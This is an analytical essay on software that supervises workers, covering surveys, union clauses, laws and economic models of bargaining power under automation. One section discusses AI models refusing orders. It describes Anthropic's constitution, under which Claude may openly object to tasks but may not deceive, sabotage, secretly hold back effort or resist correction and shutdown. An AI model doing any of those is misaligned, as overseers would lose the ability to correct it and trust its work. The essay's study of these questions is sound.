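Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. The OECD counts a firm as a user if it has a single tool, such as a program for drawing up shifts, even if it affects only some of the staff. Hertel-Fernandez's 69 per cent includes security cameras and tracking of work laptops. When he asked specifically about productivity monitoring, 37 per cent said it happened regularly, which is close to the 42 per cent in the larger American survey. The Eurobarometer figure includes firms that use AI for any purpose, and 36 per cent of those surveyed named performance monitoring among their current applications.

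Software probably monitors the performance of about two in five American employees and one in five European ones. The gap is approximate because the survey questions differed, but the OECD also found a gap when it asked managers on both continents the same questions. Over three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had ten or more of the 15 tools. In the four European countries, firms were about half as likely to use software to evaluate workers (35 per cent) as to instruct them (69 per cent) or monitor them (67 per cent).

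The gap is largest for discipline. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports from the same survey that 67 per cent of American firms used software to sanction workers for poor performance, compared with 4 per cent in Europe. Stan attributes this to the law, which is plausible, since most European employers need a valid reason to dismiss someone and many American ones do not. The survey can't separate the law from other causes, and the OECD also mentions managers' attitudes and negotiation with workers. Staff resistance was the second most common reason for not adopting the tools in every country except the United States, where managers more often cited a lack of skills.

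### Injury and strain

According to Eurofound, workers managed by software tend to report heavier workloads, more time pressure and greater emotional demands than other workers. Of the three uses of software in the table, performance monitoring had the clearest link to poor health. When employers added monitoring to already demanding work, workers reported more exhaustion and more trouble balancing work and family life.

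In Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 survey, Americans under more intense monitoring were more likely to feel they had to work faster than was healthy or safe, and to report anxiety and injuries. A 2023 survey of Amazon workers in several countries, published by a global union federation, found that 51 per cent thought the company's monitoring had harmed their physical health and 57 per cent their mental health. People with a complaint were probably more likely to answer a union's survey, so these percentages may be too high for Amazon's workforce as a whole.

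None of these surveys shows that the software caused the harm. Employers may monitor hard, repetitive jobs most closely, and those jobs injured people long before employers used scanners. The better evidence on cause comes from inside Amazon. In December 2024 the staff of a US Senate committee reported that the company's internal studies had linked the pace of work to injuries. Amazon said the report misrepresented those studies. Workers on Ford's chassis line would have expected such a link. It suggests that the target matters more than the means of measuring it, since an employer could use the same scanners with a lower target.

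### What union contracts say

The UAW's stewards had a right to see how GM arrived at a standard, and some unions have now negotiated similar clauses for software. In January and February 2025, Hertel-Fernandez and the polling company YouGov asked 1,634 American union members whether their contract required their employer to do any of six things with automated monitoring tools. Thirty-eight per cent said their contract had at least one such clause, and 42 per cent did not know. About two-thirds of those who felt able to answer therefore reported a clause, though most of them reported only one or two.

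The most common clause, which 23 per cent reported, requires the employer to notify workers before introducing a tool. Next, at 18 per cent, comes a duty to explain how it will use the data. Rights over the data themselves are the rarest. Only 12 per cent reported a right to correct mistakes, and the right to see the data is about as scarce. (Hertel-Fernandez's summary calls access the rarest clause, while his detailed results put correction last.)

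Members with older contracts were more likely to report such a clause, which is surprising given how recent much of the technology is. Among members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier, 51 per cent reported one, compared with 36 per cent for contracts from 2024 or 2025. Members were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause if their union had prepared to strike, and the same was true if it had let members attend the negotiations. Both differences remained when Hertel-Fernandez allowed for sector, union and personal characteristics. Unions that prepared to strike may simply have won more on every issue.

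Thirty-eight per cent of members agreed that they had "meaningful input" into how their workplace used technology and 34 per cent disagreed, though the most common single answer was strong disagreement. Members with a clause on notification, explanation, access or correction were more likely to feel that they had influence. The link did not hold for clauses limiting what the employer may collect or giving a right to dispute a decision, though these look like the strongest checks of the six.

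This could mean that members value information more than formal limits, but the survey can't show that any clause gave them a say. A member who goes to meetings is likely both to know what is in the contract and to feel influential. Strong unions may both win clauses and make members feel that managers listen to them. The survey took place only once, so nobody can compare members before and after they gained a clause. It also measured what members believed, and a worker can feel consulted about a system that her employer would have installed anyway.

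Knowing how a system works does not guarantee influence over it either. Of the members who strongly agreed that they understood how monitoring tools affected their jobs, 28 per cent did not agree that they had a say, compared with 86 per cent of those who strongly disagreed that they understood this.

The union at the news organisation Politico enforced a contract clause and got AI tools removed. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* recounts that managers introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and that the tools made mistakes. The journalists took the company to arbitration, and the company dismantled the tools. This went further than anything the UAW could do under GM's management rights clause. However, Politico's tools produced text for readers and did not supervise anyone. Inaccurate news also embarrasses a publisher, so the company had its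 own reasons to give way. An employer whose monitoring software works well has less reason to remove it.

The journalists' union, the NewsGuild, has between 85 and 90 contracts with AI clauses. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, the contract requires managers to notify the union and negotiate before they use new AI tools, and provides that AI should support workers, not replace them. But unions represent only 11.2 per cent of American workers, and 1.1 per cent in finance. And although workers in manufacturing and retail report more electronic monitoring than average, union members there are among the least likely to report an AI clause.

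### State laws in America

Congress has passed no law on algorithmic management, so the limits that apply to workers without a union come mostly from the states. California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires large employers to tell workers in writing what quotas they have to meet and what happens if they miss them. It also bans quotas so high that they keep workers from taking meal breaks or using the toilet. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

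These laws depend on what counts as a quota. In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, and argued that it did not use quotas because it evaluated workers by comparing them with their colleagues. Such a comparison may be worse for workers than a fixed number, since the target rises whenever their colleagues speed up.

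California's unions then tried to limit how employers use software to discipline workers. Their first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, would have made employers tell workers in advance which automated systems they used in decisions about them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, complaining that it made firms give notice of using "even the most innocuous tools". The unions then proposed a narrower bill, SB 947, without the advance notice requirement. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, although the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

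SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, examples of the person's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't, the employer may not use the result. An employer that does use it must tell the worker in writing that the decision relied primarily on software, and the worker can ask for a description of the data the software used.

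SmarterArticles compares this with the arrangement Amazon described in 2019, in which supervisors could override the system, and raises the concern that reviewers will simply sign what the software produces. The researcher Ben Wagner calls this quasi-automation, in which a person serves only as a rubber stamp. The concern is reasonable, but SB 947 is stricter than a power to override, because a dismissal can't go ahead until a reviewer finds supporting evidence, even if no supervisor objects. That evidence could still be weak, because a personnel file may consist largely of warnings from the same software.

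Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Workers cannot sue, and the maximum penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer broke the rule in 300 dismissals and each counted as one violation, it would owe at most $150,000. The 1915 stopwatch ban, by contrast, put the supervisor's salary at risk. SB 947 also does not limit the target or the monitoring, so a worker who keeps her job gets little from it.

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes three related bills that Newsom signed on the same day. One restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. Another generally bans electronic surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The third requires employers to disclose when AI or automation is the main cause of a mass layoff they already have to announce. In New Jersey, unions are campaigning for a broader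 bill on AI at work, the FAIR Act NJ, which would also stop employers from using AI to monitor people off the clock.

### Europe's rules on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given European workers some protection since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software alone makes and that significantly affect them. In 2023 the EU's highest court interpreted this right broadly in a case about a bank loan. It held that the automated credit score was the real decision, not the bank employee's later refusal, because the employee had no real influence on the outcome. OnLabor concludes that an employer who merely approves an algorithm's suggestion may be breaking the law. That same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of decisions to remove drivers from its app was merely symbolic.

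The GDPR protects people's data but not their working conditions. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can fully comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets, unfair schedules or excessive pressure.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is more specific, but it covers only people who find work through apps and similar platforms. By one estimate there were 28.3 million of them in the EU in 2022, and 93 per cent were formally self-employed. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) goes through its rules on software:

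- A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract.
- Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of a decision, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.
- Platforms must tell workers, by their first working day, which automated systems monitor them and make decisions about them.
- They may not process data on workers' emotions or private conversations, collect data while they are off work, or predict whether they will join a union or a strike.
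- They must assess the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

The Directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work. The platform then has to prove otherwise.

It would protect a courier whose app locks her out without giving a reason. Its benefit is less clear for a rider who slips down a ranking and gets worse shifts, because each decision may be too minor to require human involvement. Two years is also a long time between assessments, because a platform can change its software overnight.

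EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. On that day the European Commission, the EU's executive, was still urging them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). A French government mission had published 30 recommendations for implementing it only a month earlier.

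The EU's AI Act extends beyond platforms. It treats AI systems for hiring, allocating tasks and monitoring or evaluating workers as high-risk, so their makers must manage risks, keep documentation and design the systems for human oversight. Most of these duties fall on the companies that supply the software rather than the employers who use it. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU passed an amendment in July that postponed them to 2 December 2027.

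Even then they will leave out much of the software that employers use. A program that counts scans and compares the total with a target may not be AI, and the OECD notes that rules on AI cover only some algorithmic management tools. The Army's stopwatch ban had a similar gap, but Germany's rule on monitoring devices does not.

The Commission has promised to deal with ordinary workplaces in a Quality Jobs Act, which would include a chapter on algorithmic management. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt the Act in early December 2026, but there was no sign by 5 December that it had. Once the Commission adopts it, the Act will still be a proposal that the European Parliament and national governments can amend. Europe's union confederation has already complained that the plans are not ambitious enough and that some options would not be binding,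 as Italian Network's *LAVORO/SICUREZZA SOC* (2026) reports.

### An experiment with consultation

Most of these laws apply once an employer has chosen a system. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, a 2025 OECD working paper, Milanez tested whether workers could usefully help design one. The experiment, with workers at three German manufacturing firms, simulated an algorithmic management system with adjustable settings that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should operate.

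They agreed on a design that, in their judgement, kept the productivity gains and improved the workers' jobs. Aloisi and De Stefano cite this as a finding that consultation preserved productivity while improving job quality. That slightly overstates the result, because the participants expected these gains based on a simulation, and nobody measured them in a working factory. Milanez calls for larger studies in more countries and sectors.

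The experiment weakens the argument that any concession to workers must reduce the firm's output. A manager choosing a system alone has little reason to look for a design that is easier on workers, and may not know what such a design would involve. But the German managers were used to dealing with works councils, which can delay a real monitoring system. An employer who can ignore the workers' answer may put less effort into the discussion.

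Consultation elsewhere is often much weaker. In the OECD's employer survey, 63 per cent of firms said they consulted workers about these tools. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response from the body that represents unions at the OECD, notes that firms mostly consulted managers. It also cites evidence from the Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions and take part in introducing the system.

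## Checks that depend on people being needed

Software that supervises workers doesn't replace them, so their employer still needs them to turn up. Quitting, restriction of output, strikes and reliance on human supervisors all limit the employer's control because of that need. AI will probably weaken these four checks at different times, because an employer can stop relying on people's decisions long before it stops relying on their labour.

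### A scheduling office in four stages

Imagine an insurance company with 200 claims handlers. Ten people in its scheduling office decide who works which hours and who gets which claims.

At first, software only measures how long each handler takes over each type of claim, and the schedulers consult these figures when they draw up the weekly rota. Then it recommends a rota, which takes effect only if a scheduler approves it. Later it decides the rota, which goes straight to the handlers, and the company keeps two schedulers for exceptions, such as a handler whose child is ill. Finally, the software also settles the claims, and almost no handlers are left to schedule.

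| What the software does | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|
| Measures | Schedulers can refuse to draw up a harsh rota, and handlers can refuse to work it |
| Recommends | Schedulers can reject a draft, though they may have to explain why; handlers as before |
| Decides, with people handling exceptions | Two schedulers, but only in the cases that reach them; handlers as before |
| Also does the work | Owners, senior managers, and the people who supply and maintain the software |

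Decision authority formally passes to the software when the company stops requiring a scheduler's approval, but it may pass earlier in practice. A scheduler who has found nothing wrong with the drafts for months will probably approve the next one after a glance. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI labour closely, because AI would do too much work too fast.

A company can move through these stages without planning to. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that AI is more likely to do a step in a job if it already does the neighbouring steps. Once software drafts the rota, for example, it is convenient to let it send the rota out and handle requests to swap shifts. They also find that AI does less in jobs where the steps it could do are scattered among steps it can't. The order of the stages can also vary. An insurer could automate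 simple claims while people still wrote the rota by hand.

### Holding back, and help from supervisors

Restricting output gets harder as soon as the software starts measuring how long each claim takes. Handlers can hold back only while the company doesn't know how fast they could work. Once the software settles even a few claims by itself, the company also has a comparison that the handlers can't influence. They could still protect their pace on unusual claims, where nobody else knows how long the work should take.

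AI may also give workers new slack that they can hide from employers. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to get through documentation and routine debugging faster, and spends the saved time refining a tool they enjoy working on. Payroll records may show almost no sign of this, but an employer who tracked tasks as well as hours would see it, so this freedom may not last.

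The schedulers can protect people for longer. While the rota still needs their approval, a scheduler can move an exhausted handler to a lighter shift or warn a friend that managers are watching her figures. This check was never very reliable, and British supervisors who sabotaged the Bedaux system seem to have rarely stopped it. But it takes only a few sympathetic people and no union. The two schedulers who stay on to handle exceptions can still bend a rule for someone, but they no longer see the ordinary rota, so they may not notice if it gets harsher.

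### Quitting a job that the employer may not refill

Ford had to replace nearly every man who walked out in 1913, but an insurer with good enough software may not need to replace a handler who resigns. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, model firms that compare the cost of automating each vacant job with the gain. If the cost is lower, the firm automates the job and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it advertises for a worker. Each resignation creates a vacancy that such a firm might automate, so handlers who quit in protest could speed up the automation of their own jobs.

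In Leduc and Liu's model, the threat of automation holds wages down even in jobs that no firm has automated. The threat is greatest in a boom, when workers would otherwise find it easiest to leave. Evidence from American industries over about two decades broadly fits the model. When computing equipment became cheaper, real wages fell more in industries where automation was a greater risk, even after Leduc and Liu allowed for union membership and for how easily the work could move abroad. Vacancies also rose more and unemployment fell more in those industries. The threat therefore seems to have lowered pay without reducing employment. These are only correlations, though, and ordinary computers could do much less than AI.

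Until software can settle claims, the handlers can still put some pressure on their employer by quitting. That pressure will weaken sooner if other insurers automate at the same time, because handlers who quit need jobs elsewhere.

### What a strike costs the employer

Suppose the insurer earns 100 a day before paying its handlers, whose wages total 40 a day. When they strike, it stops paying them and uses software to keep a share *r* of its business going, so it loses 100(1 − *r*) a day in earnings. If the software costs 5 a day to run, the figures are as follows.

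| Share kept going (*r*) | Earnings lost per day | Normal daily profit | Daily profit during the strike | Highest wage bill worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no software) | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 60 | 90 | 10 |

Without software, the company loses its entire profit during a strike and has a strong reason to settle. If software keeps 60 per cent of its business going, the company is only 5 a day worse off than usual, while the strikers lose 40. At 95 per cent, it makes 30 a day more during the strike than when the handlers are working, so it would not want them back at their old wage.

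The last column shows how the cost of replacement caps the wage. With the handlers at work, the company makes 100 − *w*, where *w* is their wage bill. Without them it makes 100*r* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of the software. It gains by employing them only if

*w* ≤ 100(1 − *r*) + *c*

If software could do everything, *r* would be 1 and the handlers could not earn more than the software would cost. That limit can fall over time. Anthropic, an AI company, says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its latest top models are cheaper than the versions they replaced and produce output up to 30 per cent faster.

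In a real strike, *r* would change. Difficult claims would pile up and customers might leave, so a company that managed well for a day could be in trouble after a month. Workers can also try to lower *r*, as the Flint strikers did by occupying the plants so that nobody could replace them. But claims handlers who occupied their office would not stop a program running in a distant data centre. The employer can also raise *r* before negotiations begin by buying software that it doesn't yet intend to use.

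The example also shows that losing control over work to software is different from no longer being needed, though people often confuse the two. Software could write every rota while the company still needed all 200 handlers to settle claims. A strike by the two remaining schedulers would hardly matter, but a strike by the handlers would cost the company as much as ever. Workers who already take orders from software can therefore still have a great deal of leverage, and this is probably the best time to use it.

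Workers who win higher pay can shorten the period in which employers need them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that employers target automation at jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Automating these jobs saves employers the most, and some of the jobs pay well because workers bargained successfully.

### When the last human task is a bottleneck

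The best reason to doubt that automation weakens workers is that it may make those who remain more important. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) develops this argument from an older economic model named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, a job consists of several essential tasks, and the quality of each multiplies the value of the others, so if one task fails completely, the whole product is worthless.

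Suppose a claims handler spends two hours a day on each of four tasks: reading the file, checking the policy, judging whether the claim is honest and talking to the claimant. She does each at a quality of 1, and her output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Software then takes over the file and the policy and does them as well as she did, which leaves her four hours for each of the other two tasks. If quality rises in proportion to time, each of those reaches 2, and output is 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. Output would rise even if the software did its tasks only 60 per cent as well as she had, because 0.6 × 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 1.44.

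Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the general case. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and each hour adds *a* to the quality of a task. If software does *k* of the tasks at quality θ, output is

θ^*k* × (*ah* / (*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

The argument depends only on people doing their remaining tasks better when they have more time for them. Doubling the time probably won't double the quality, since there is only so much to learn from a phone call with a claimant.

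Half the handler's job is now automated, but if she strikes, the company loses the value of the whole job, because the software's half is worth nothing without hers. The share of tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to *r*. Software could do 90 per cent of a job while *r* stayed at zero, and the employer would have four times as much to lose as before. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise under partial automation, and that the usual measures of how exposed jobs are to AI overstate how many workers it will displace.

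This power ends when software can do the last task well enough. Suppose the company automates a third task, so the handler spends all eight hours judging whether claims are honest and reaches a quality of 4. If software can make that judgement at a quality of 1, the company can maintain a quarter of its output without her, and at a quality of 3.8 it can maintain 95 per cent.

Workers could suddenly stop being needed. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the employer must still pay her after automating this one, but if it is her last, automating it saves her whole salary. The incentive to automate is therefore strongest when only one human task is left. One reader of Imas's essay summarized its message to office workers as "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." Gans is less certain about pay in the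 period before the last task is automated, because the worker's contribution may still be growing while the employer's alternative to her improves.

Being a bottleneck also benefits some workers more than others. If each handler becomes four times as productive and customers don't want many more policies, the company will employ fewer handlers. Those who stay may each have more power, like the West Coast dockworkers who could still close the ports after containers had reduced their numbers. Narrow jobs offer much less protection. Imas contrasts a management consultant, who has at least seven or eight tasks that depend on each other, with a long-distance truck driver, whose job is mostly driving. Many warehouse jobs are also narrow, so the people whom software already supervises most closely may never get the extra leverage.

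Gains for workers in one firm also don't guarantee gains for workers as a whole. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical study, automation makes labour more productive but also crowds people into fewer tasks. If tasks depend on each other strongly enough, these effects eventually cancel out and wages stop growing. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which models the approach of AI that can do any work a person can, wages rise while automation is partial and collapse as it nears completion, unless enough tasks always remain too complex for AI. Whether they will depends on what AI turns out to be able to do, which economic models can't determine.

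### Whether technology was the cause before

Bivens and Zipperer (2024) object to putting technology at the centre of the story. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, a report for the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning American think tank, they argue that American workers lost leverage after 1979 because of political choices. Governments failed to protect union organising from hostile employers, let the minimum wage fall behind and tolerated high unemployment. Employers then used new technology to claim more of what their firms produced, which they could do only because they already had more bargaining power than workers.

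Bivens and Zipperer's best evidence is the late 1990s. Unemployment was unusually low and most workers got healthy pay rises, even though the internet was spreading and productivity growth had jumped. If technology was the problem, workers should have suffered. They also recall that in the mid-2010s many employers used software to reject applicants who had been out of work for more than six months. Banning the software would have helped some unemployed people at the expense of others, whereas creating more jobs would have helped nearly all of them.

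Bivens and Zipperer are probably right about the past. Unions, contracts and labour law strongly influenced how earlier technologies affected workers. Even Leduc and Liu, who stress the threat of automation, cite research that found technology less important than the decline of unions and the growing power of shareholders. The argument is a weaker guide to the future, because low unemployment gives workers leverage by making them hard to replace, and it can't help much if employers have a good substitute for them. Bivens and Zipperer accept that AI could turn out differently from earlier technologies, but in March 2024 they saw no evidence that it had.

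### How far replacement has gone

AI can now do much more paid work than it could then. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When researchers introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, a sixfold rise in less than a year. Anthropic has since released improved versions of that model.

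An employer can't read *r* off this index. A freelance project comes with a brief and a clear end, while much of an employee's work depends on knowing the firm and its customers. Someone also has to work out which results are good enough. But during a strike, an employer might accept work it would normally send back.

The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' regular tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then reported that none of six models tested, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, if a job has four essential tasks and software does each at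 65 per cent of the required quality, the software's output is only about 18 per cent of the worker's (0.65 to the power of four). This would help explain why AI can do so much and still replace few people outright.

The effect on jobs is harder to see. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the 2005–19 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have produced this gap mostly by hiring fewer people rather than by dismissing them.

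AI is only a possible cause. Interest rates also rose, and many firms cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The fall began in the spring of 2023, when AI could do far less than it can now, which also suggests another cause. A comparison between industries gives more direct evidence of AI's role. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–26 average, while the share in the economy as a whole barely changed. That drop is small, and it doesn't show what caused the much larger gap in employment.

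Demand for people is also growing in some places. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. One would expect this if people were still bottlenecks in those projects.

If employers replace people mainly by not hiring them, the four checks will do little to prevent it. Someone who never gets the job can't quit it, slow down or go on strike. Existing staff may not object either, because nobody is threatening their jobs. The dockworkers' buyout similarly protected the men already on the waterfront and gave later arrivals no share.

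### AI systems that refuse orders

Reliance on human supervisors is the only one of the four checks that AI developers have tried to rebuild. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its general-access Claude models, which it uses in training to shape their behavior. In it, Anthropic says that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed soldiers, officials and employees to cooperate, and that replacing those people with AI could remove an important check. Anthropic therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" such a project needs, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic.

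Refusal by AI models could work better than human refusal in one respect. A dictator whose soldiers won't fire can look for others who will, and an employer can look for strikebreakers, but if every copy of a model refuses, switching to another copy won't help. The same uniformity also makes the check fragile. Soldiers have to be won over individually, while a way around one copy's refusal will probably work on all of them.

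The refusal also covers much less than a foreman's reluctance did. Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by whether the people seeking it use fair methods, answer to courts and elections, and act openly. An insurer that raises its handlers' targets within the law would easily pass this test. Anthropic also tells Claude to follow a business customer's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them, much as a new employee would. Claude might refuse to falsify a handler's record, but it would presumably write a rota that left her exhausted. Ordinary business decisions can lead to gradual disempowerment without anyone giving an illegitimate order, and a refusal meant to stop a coup would not block them.

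Anthropic also limits how Claude may refuse. Claude can openly object to a task and decline it as a "conscientious objector", much as Watertown's moulders did, but it must not deceive people, sabotage the work or secretly hold back effort as Midvale's machinists did. It also must not resist legitimate efforts to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. When human oversight conflicts with Claude's own ethical judgement, Claude should generally put oversight first, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

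This is a sensible precaution, but people still control whether a model refuses. Anthropic can rewrite the constitution or train a model that refuses less. The constitution covers only general-access models, so a model Anthropic trains for a specialised use could follow different rules. An employer or a government that dislikes one company's refusals can buy from another. Human supervisors were different because their employer had not created them. Taylor's foremen went easy on workmen who were their close friends, and he could not train them to disregard those friendships.

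Making the refusal impossible to override would not be a good solution. An AI system that could block any order, with nobody able to correct it, would itself hold decision authority, and people would lose the control that the refusal was meant to protect. A better arrangement might let outsiders test what a model refuses and require public approval before anyone weakened those refusals. Developers and their customers would have little reason to accept this voluntarily, so it would need a law, and its strength would depend on the people enforcing that law.

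## Checks that depend on contracts, laws and votes

A contract or a law can bind an employer even when it no longer needs the workers protected. If the insurer's contract with its claims handlers promised two years' pay to anyone dismissed, the company would owe them that money however good its software became. But workers usually win such protections while employers or politicians need something from them, and the protections may not last once that need is gone.

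### Why states gave people rights

Kulveit and colleagues base their view of the state partly on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that rulers became more responsive because they relied on their subjects for labour, taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs motivated citizen soldiers has a reason to give citizens political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think this applies even to some dictatorships, such as those in South Korea and Taiwan, which had to invest in public education and the rule of law. Those investments helped turn both into democracies after about two generations. If AI took over these roles, governments would no longer have these reasons, and they would have less to lose by rolling back civil liberties.

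The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson gave a different explanation in 2000 for why Western countries extended the vote. In their model, a ruling elite fears a revolution. It could hand out money to prevent one, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. The vote is a more believable promise because the poor can use it to keep redistribution going afterwards. This is more encouraging than Tilly's account because the vote outlasts the threat that produced it, but the model assumes that the elite can't take the vote back.

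Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can affect who holds power, by voting or by threatening the regime. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they compare AI with oil, but think AI would have a stronger effect than oil because it could also replace soldiers and officials and would never run out. They would treat it as a warning sign if income from AI companies became as important to a state as oil is to Norway (about 30 per cent of state revenue) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent). In 2022, corporate taxes of all kinds supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country.

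Their evidence from oil states is mixed, as they acknowledge. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle controlled the money.

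Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on their people when they think it will help them stay in power. Oman's sultan, for example, took over in 1970 in the middle of a left-wing rebellion. A ruler who doesn't need his people's labour may therefore still treat them well if he fears them. AI may weaken this check, because Kulveit and colleagues expect it to help states predict unrest and stop it early.

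Norway gives more reason for hope. It had universal suffrage, independent courts and strong unions decades before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its citizens have shared in the proceeds. This suggests that the institutions a country has when oil money arrives make a large difference. But Norway still needed its people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need its people.

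### Why rights might last anyway

Courts keep applying old laws, officials follow them out of habit, and politicians who try to repeal a popular right may lose the next election. Some groups with almost no economic leverage have even gained rights. In 1972 federal courts in Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C., ordered schools to admit disabled children they had turned away, and in 1975 Congress gave disabled children nationwide a right to schooling. Some of these children would never be able to do paid work or serve in the army, and none of them could vote.

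But their parents could. A state will protect people it doesn't need if enough of the people it does need insist on it. The disagreement is about what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone, and no country has ever been in that position.

Being needed is also not enough to protect people from employers and officials who can use force, and a written right does little unless somebody enforces it. After the American Civil War, Southern landowners depended heavily on Black workers, and from 1870 the Constitution forbade states to deny men the vote because of their race. Yet from about 1890, with that amendment still in place, Southern states took the vote away from most Black men with poll taxes, literacy tests and violence. The federal government did little to stop them until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

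The form of a protection also affects how long it lasts. General Motors' 1950 contract ran for five years, after which the union had to negotiate again. An employer that no longer needs its workers has little reason to offer them another contract. Congress had to renew the stopwatch ban every year, whereas a permanent statute stays in force until its opponents get a majority to repeal it. Workers who expect to lose bargaining power would therefore do better to put their protections into permanent law while they can.

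### What a legal check needs

To enforce a limit on managerial control, someone has to notice a violation, know who is responsible, understand enough to prove it, and do all this while enforcement can still make a difference.

The stopwatch ban did well on the first two of these, since workers could see the watch and the supervisor's own salary was at risk. Software can harm workers without any single act that they could report. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on sites such as Taskrabbit and Upwork who stay available for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. Search rankings and ratings help determine who gets offers, so a freelancer can lose her income without anyone rejecting her. Wang asks whether workers and regulators will see such decisions clearly enough to challenge them under Europe's new rules.

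It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. If the insurer's software produces a rota that exhausts people, the cause could be the manager who set its goals, the firm that sold it or the company that trained the underlying model. A law can avoid much of this argument by making the employer legally responsible for the result, whoever caused it.

An inspector then has to understand what went wrong. A union steward at General Motors could check a production standard with arithmetic, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI decisions may be too complex for people to review properly, and that the reviewers may have to rely on other AI systems. Inspecting results can avoid this problem. An inspector can establish that warehouse workers miss their meal breaks without knowing how the software chose their target.

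The main kinds of workplace law differ in what an inspector has to prove.

| Legal form | Example | What an inspector must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a device | US stopwatch ban, 1915 | A supervisor used the device | Employers can control the work in other ways |
| Duty on the employer | California's warehouse quota law | Quotas kept workers from their breaks | Employers dispute what counts as a quota |
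| Human review | California's SB 947 | The reviewer had other evidence for the dismissal | Weak evidence may be enough |
| Consent | German works councils | The employer went ahead without an agreement | It covers few subjects, and many workplaces have no council |

Consent rights do best on these tests. It is clear whether an agreement exists and that the employer is responsible for getting one, and the works council can hire an expert before the system affects anyone. But Germany's consent rule doesn't cover replacing workers, and employees elect the council, so the check could disappear along with the workforce. Requiring consent for automation itself would help people who still have jobs, though employers would resist this more than a rule on cameras.

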